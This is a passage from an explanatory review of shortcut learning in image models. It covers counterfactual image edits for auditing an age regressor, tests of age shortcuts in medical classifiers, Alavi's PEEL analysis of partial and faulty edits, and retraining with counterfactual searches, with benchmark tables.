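An auditor could similarly plant a shortcut in an age regressor by adding three years to its estimate whenever a glasses detector finds glasses. The measured shift should then rise by three years, which would confirm that the detector recognises the painted glasses. This test wouldn't reveal whether the edit also added wrinkles, because they would affect the original and modified regressors equally.

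Cohen and colleagues also compared relative changes with the correlations in CelebA's labels, using 400 images per attribute. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the labels, yet lowering the "male" score hardly changed the "big nose" score. Pointy noses and smiling were only weakly correlated, but lowering the "pointy nose" score also lowered the "smiling" score. The classifiers shared every layer except the last, much as Ha and Bender's regressor reused a classifier's features. Sharing features may therefore give a model a dependence that the correlations in its data wouldn't predict. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoder that redraws the faces changed the nose and the smile together.

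### Varying what a model encodes

A model can encode a feature without using it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test this on chest X-rays. The classifiers looked for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the suspected shortcut was the patient's age. Each network had a second output that predicted age. Depending on a setting, training either encouraged the shared layers to encode age or penalised them for it. The team trained 125 classifiers, five from different random starts at each of 25 settings.

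For each classifier, they measured how strongly it encoded age, using a linear probe on the last layer of features. They also measured unfairness by how steeply the error rates changed with the patient's age. If the classifiers use age as a shortcut, the ones that encode it less should be fairer.

Brown and colleagues then changed the link between age and effusion by dropping some of the training images. In the biased version, patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than the others, and models that encoded age less tended to be fairer (a rank correlation of 0.67). The correlation was 0.22 in the original data, where the age gap was about three years, and was not significant in a version with matched ages.

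The clearest evidence comes from classifiers that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of patient age after training on the biased data, but by only 1.6% after training on the matched data. So about the same amount of encoded information can have a large effect on the output or almost none.

They also examined a skin-disease classifier that was worse at recognising acne in older patients. People with acne were 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model encoded age strongly. But changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness ($p=0.07$), so age may not have caused the unequal performance.

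Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its size, and they tested it on classifiers. Developers could add a second output for glasses to an age regressor in the same way and check whether the paired shift grows as the model encodes glasses more strongly. This requires training many versions of the model, so an outside auditor with a single finished regressor couldn't do it.

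In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues studied one trained classifier on real data, without planting a correlation. The classifier identified Parkinson's disease from brain scans of 835 people at nine sites. When the researchers used a causal generative model to remove the influence of the site from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing the influence of sex changed it by only 0.004.

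This method doesn't repaint the image, so it avoids visible editing errors. But if the sites recruited patients at different stages of Parkinson's, removing site information might also remove real signs of the disease. For a regressor like Ha and Bender's, where a single linear layer turns the features into an age, the effect of changing the activations would be measured in years.

### A planted test for glasses

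An age regressor would allow a more exact version of these experiments. A researcher could choose which photographs to keep, as Brown and colleagues did, and create training sets in which people with glasses are on average 12, 6 or 0 years older than everyone else. In the small model with a noisy face cue ($s=12$), glasses should then add 6, 3 and 0 years to the predicted age, respectively.

The researcher would train a regressor on each set and run the same glasses edits on all three. If the average shifts were 8, 5 and 2 years, two years of each shift would probably come from the editor, for example because it also adds wrinkles. A regressor with frozen features might still respond to glasses after training on the unlinked set, because a single feature can encode both frames and wrinkles. Training all the layers from random weights would therefore be better.

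### When edits cover only some of the shortcuts

The same kind of edit can also reduce a model's dependence on a shortcut. If a training program adds or removes glasses at random and keeps each person's true age as the label, glasses no longer help predict age. But most datasets contain several shortcuts, and the edits may cover only some of them. Alavi analyzed this case in a linear model of classification, as the theory behind PEEL.

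In this model, a feature that agrees with the correct label with probability $p$ has a salience of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Retraining on random edits removes the influence of every shortcut the edits cover. The model then gets a case right if the salience of the core feature plus the saliences of the remaining shortcuts that point to the right answer exceeds the total salience of the remaining shortcuts that point to the wrong one.

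Suppose a classifier decides whether people are over 40. Wrinkles are the core feature, with a salience of 2, and the shortcuts are glasses (1) and a necktie (2.5). These numbers are invented. The table gives the totals for people over 40 who have wrinkles.

| Person | No edits | Glasses edited | Tie edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses and tie | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Glasses, no tie | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |
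| Tie, no glasses | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Editing only the glasses makes the classifier wrong about people with glasses and no tie. Before retraining, the glasses and wrinkles together outweighed the missing tie. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. The lowest total still rises, from −1.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts. Editing only the tie would be enough here, because wrinkles outweigh glasses.

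Alavi planted shortcuts in real networks to test the theory. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added patterns, each matching the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four patterns raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% possible from the animals alone. But covering a helpful pattern while leaving a misleading one visible lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

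The effect was milder in bird photographs where the background and a watermark both predicted the type of bird. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs with a misleading watermark. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs with a misleading background. Covering both raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%.

Regressors may also come to rely more on the shortcuts that remain. Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, and a regressor has three cues, each equal to the true age plus independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 12 years. The best prediction gives each cue a weight of one quarter. If edits make one cue useless, the other two each get a weight of one third. Retraining on glasses edits could therefore increase the effect of earrings, so developers should measure the effects of several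 accessories before and after retraining. Alavi cites Khani and Liang (2021), who showed that removing a spurious feature in regression can lower accuracy and harm some groups more than others.

### When retraining includes bad edits

A false accept is an edit that passes the checks even though it changed the core feature. Suppose an edit replaces a cat with a dog but keeps the label "cat". Retraining on it teaches the network to distrust the animal itself. In Alavi's linear model, with equal numbers in both classes, the model stays right about every group whose core feature is correct as long as the share of false accepts is below

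$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}.$$

Here $p$ is the reliability of the core feature, $R$ is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and $\sigma(R)=1/(1+e^{-R})$. In the necktie example, $p$ is about 0.88. Retraining tolerates about 20% false accepts if the edits cover only the tie, which leaves $R$ at 1, and up to 50% if they cover both shortcuts.

The tolerance can be far lower when a model fits every training example. In one simulation with noiseless data, a single false accept among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance. In the bird photographs, with only the background covered, 5% false accepts lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted tolerances of 10% with one shortcut covered and 50% with both. After seeing the results, he corrected these to 3% and 21% to account for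 the unequal numbers of the two bird types, and the corrected values matched the points where accuracy broke down.

For an age regressor, the most likely editing error is adding wrinkles along with the glasses while the label stays at the person's true age. If the wrinkles make people look two years older, the regressor can fit the labels by learning to subtract two years whenever it sees glasses. A test with the same editor would then find no shift, but real glasses would lower the estimate by two years. Developers should test the retrained model with a different editor or with pairs of real photographs taken with and without glasses.

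### Results on six benchmarks

Alavi compared ordinary training with two versions of PEEL that search the model's mistakes for shortcuts. One picks from a library of exact edits, such as pasting a bird onto another background, and the other generates edits with an inpainting model. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent. The last column shows the best result in Alavi's main comparison for a method that uses shortcut labels.

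| Benchmark | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Best with shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | Background, watermark | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| UrbanCars | Background, second object | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 | 86.9 |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 44.8 | 42.8 | none | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Location | 55.1 | 73.2 | none | 80.1 |
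| Spawrious, many-to-many | Location | 34.1 | 46.5 | none | 44.1 |

Training with generated edits beat ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but it did much worse than training with exact edits wherever both were available. The main weakness was the editor. On the three benchmarks with exact edits, it rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On CelebA, the audit rejected the direct edits of gender, and in two of three runs nothing was left to train on.

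All six are classification tasks. The difference between exact and generated edits probably matters for regressors too, since a regressor can't learn to ignore glasses from an edit that fails to add them. Drawing frames onto portraits would come closest to an exact edit, but a regressor that learned to ignore drawn frames might still respond to real ones.

### Using counterfactual searches to retrain a model

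Developers can only write edits for shortcuts they already suspect. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) instead used a counterfactual search to both find and reduce a dependence. The search alters images to change the classifier's prediction, and a "teacher", either a person or a more reliable model, judges whether each altered image has really changed class. If only a shortcut changed, the image goes into the training set with its original label. The program then retrains the classifier and repeats these steps.

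To test this, they planted three shortcuts in CelebA portraits used to train a blond-hair classifier: a copyright tag in the corner, a change in brightness and a change in colour. When the shortcut matched the label in every training picture, accuracy on balanced test pictures fell to as low as 50%, the same as guessing. The searches exposed the copyright tag by fading it without changing the hair. Retraining brought accuracy closer to the 91% of a classifier trained on balanced data, and the searches then changed the hair instead.

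Developers also need to know when to stop retraining, and validation accuracy can mislead them because the validation pictures contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead used the share of altered pictures that the teacher accepted as real changes of class. In the brightness experiment, this share rose with accuracy on the balanced test pictures, while validation accuracy fell.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested the method on five classification datasets. It came first on four of them, even though the competing methods had perfect labels for the shortcuts. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the gains didn't come merely from having more images.

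The search method made a large difference. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the combinations of class and shortcut, after retraining on 1,000 images with a strong planted correlation. FastDiME builds on DiME, which is slower, and SCE is a newer search method developed from ACE.

| Task and shortcut | No retraining | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square, background brightness | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
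| Smile, copyright tag | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE worked well for the small copyright tag but not for a shortcut that filled the background. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures partly to search methods that favour changing few pixels. AC-RE, Ha and Bender's adaptation of ACE, mostly changed skin texture, while Diff-AE-RE often added glasses. An auditor using only AC-RE might not have thought to test glasses.

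Retraining a regressor this way raises a problem with labels. When a search edits a 20-year-old's face until the estimate reaches 80, it may add both glasses and wrinkles, and neither 20 nor 80 is then the right age for the altered face. A teacher would have to guess an age in between, and any tendency to judge people with glasses as older would affect the new label. Once the search has revealed glasses as a possible shortcut, it is simpler to edit only the glasses and keep the true age as the label.
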